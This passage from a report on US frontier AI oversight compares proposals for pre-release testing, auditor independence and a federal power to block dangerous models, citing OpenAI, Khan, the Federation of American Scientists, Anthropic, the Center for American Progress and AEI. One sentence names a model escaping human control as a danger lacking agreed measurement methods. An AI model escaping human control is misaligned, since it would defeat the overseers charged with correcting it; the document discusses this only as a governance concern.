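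OpenAI has proposed combining annual private audits with a compulsory test by CAISI before each release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) criticises this plan because CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the test was not finished by a deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on how many models CAISI could test in time. For example, if CAISI tests one model at a time and each test takes four weeks, it can test 13 models a year. If five companies each release four models a year, seven of the 20 will be released untested.

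Khan also doubts that private auditors are necessary. There are only about five frontier developers in the United States, so government testers might be faster and more independent than a new auditing industry. There are no agreed methods for measuring some of the dangers that OpenAI wants tested, such as a model escaping human control or AI speeding up its own development. If Congress overrode state laws before those methods existed, there could be no working state or federal rules for a time.

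### A separate clearinghouse, or a power to say no

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal body to make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit. The body would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign auditors to companies. Auditors would then have less reason to please developers, who could not switch to a more lenient auditor.

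The proposal recommends private auditors under public supervision, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of federal agencies. However, the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and a president who could replace the head of CAISI might find a way to pressure it. The larger weakness is that developers would pay the fees by choice, so a company that expected a bad report, and therefore most needed an audit, could stay out. Customers or insurers might refuse to deal with unaudited developers, as insurers did with owners of dangerous boilers, but the boiler insurers had decades of accident records.

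None of the four proposals in the table would clearly settle who can stop a dangerous release. In the same week that it received the June export-control order, Anthropic published a plan that would. It wants the government to test frontier models roughly as it certifies aircraft, and to be able to block or withdraw those that fail. Anthropic objected that the June order did not follow a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress similarly wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but subject to public disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress.

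The main argument against such a power is economic. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that licensing tends to protect established companies, which can afford the paperwork, and keep out newer ones. It would rather let standards develop from companies' experience, even if that is slower and messier. That approach worked for roof bolts and engine cowlings, but much less well for rock dust in coal mines.
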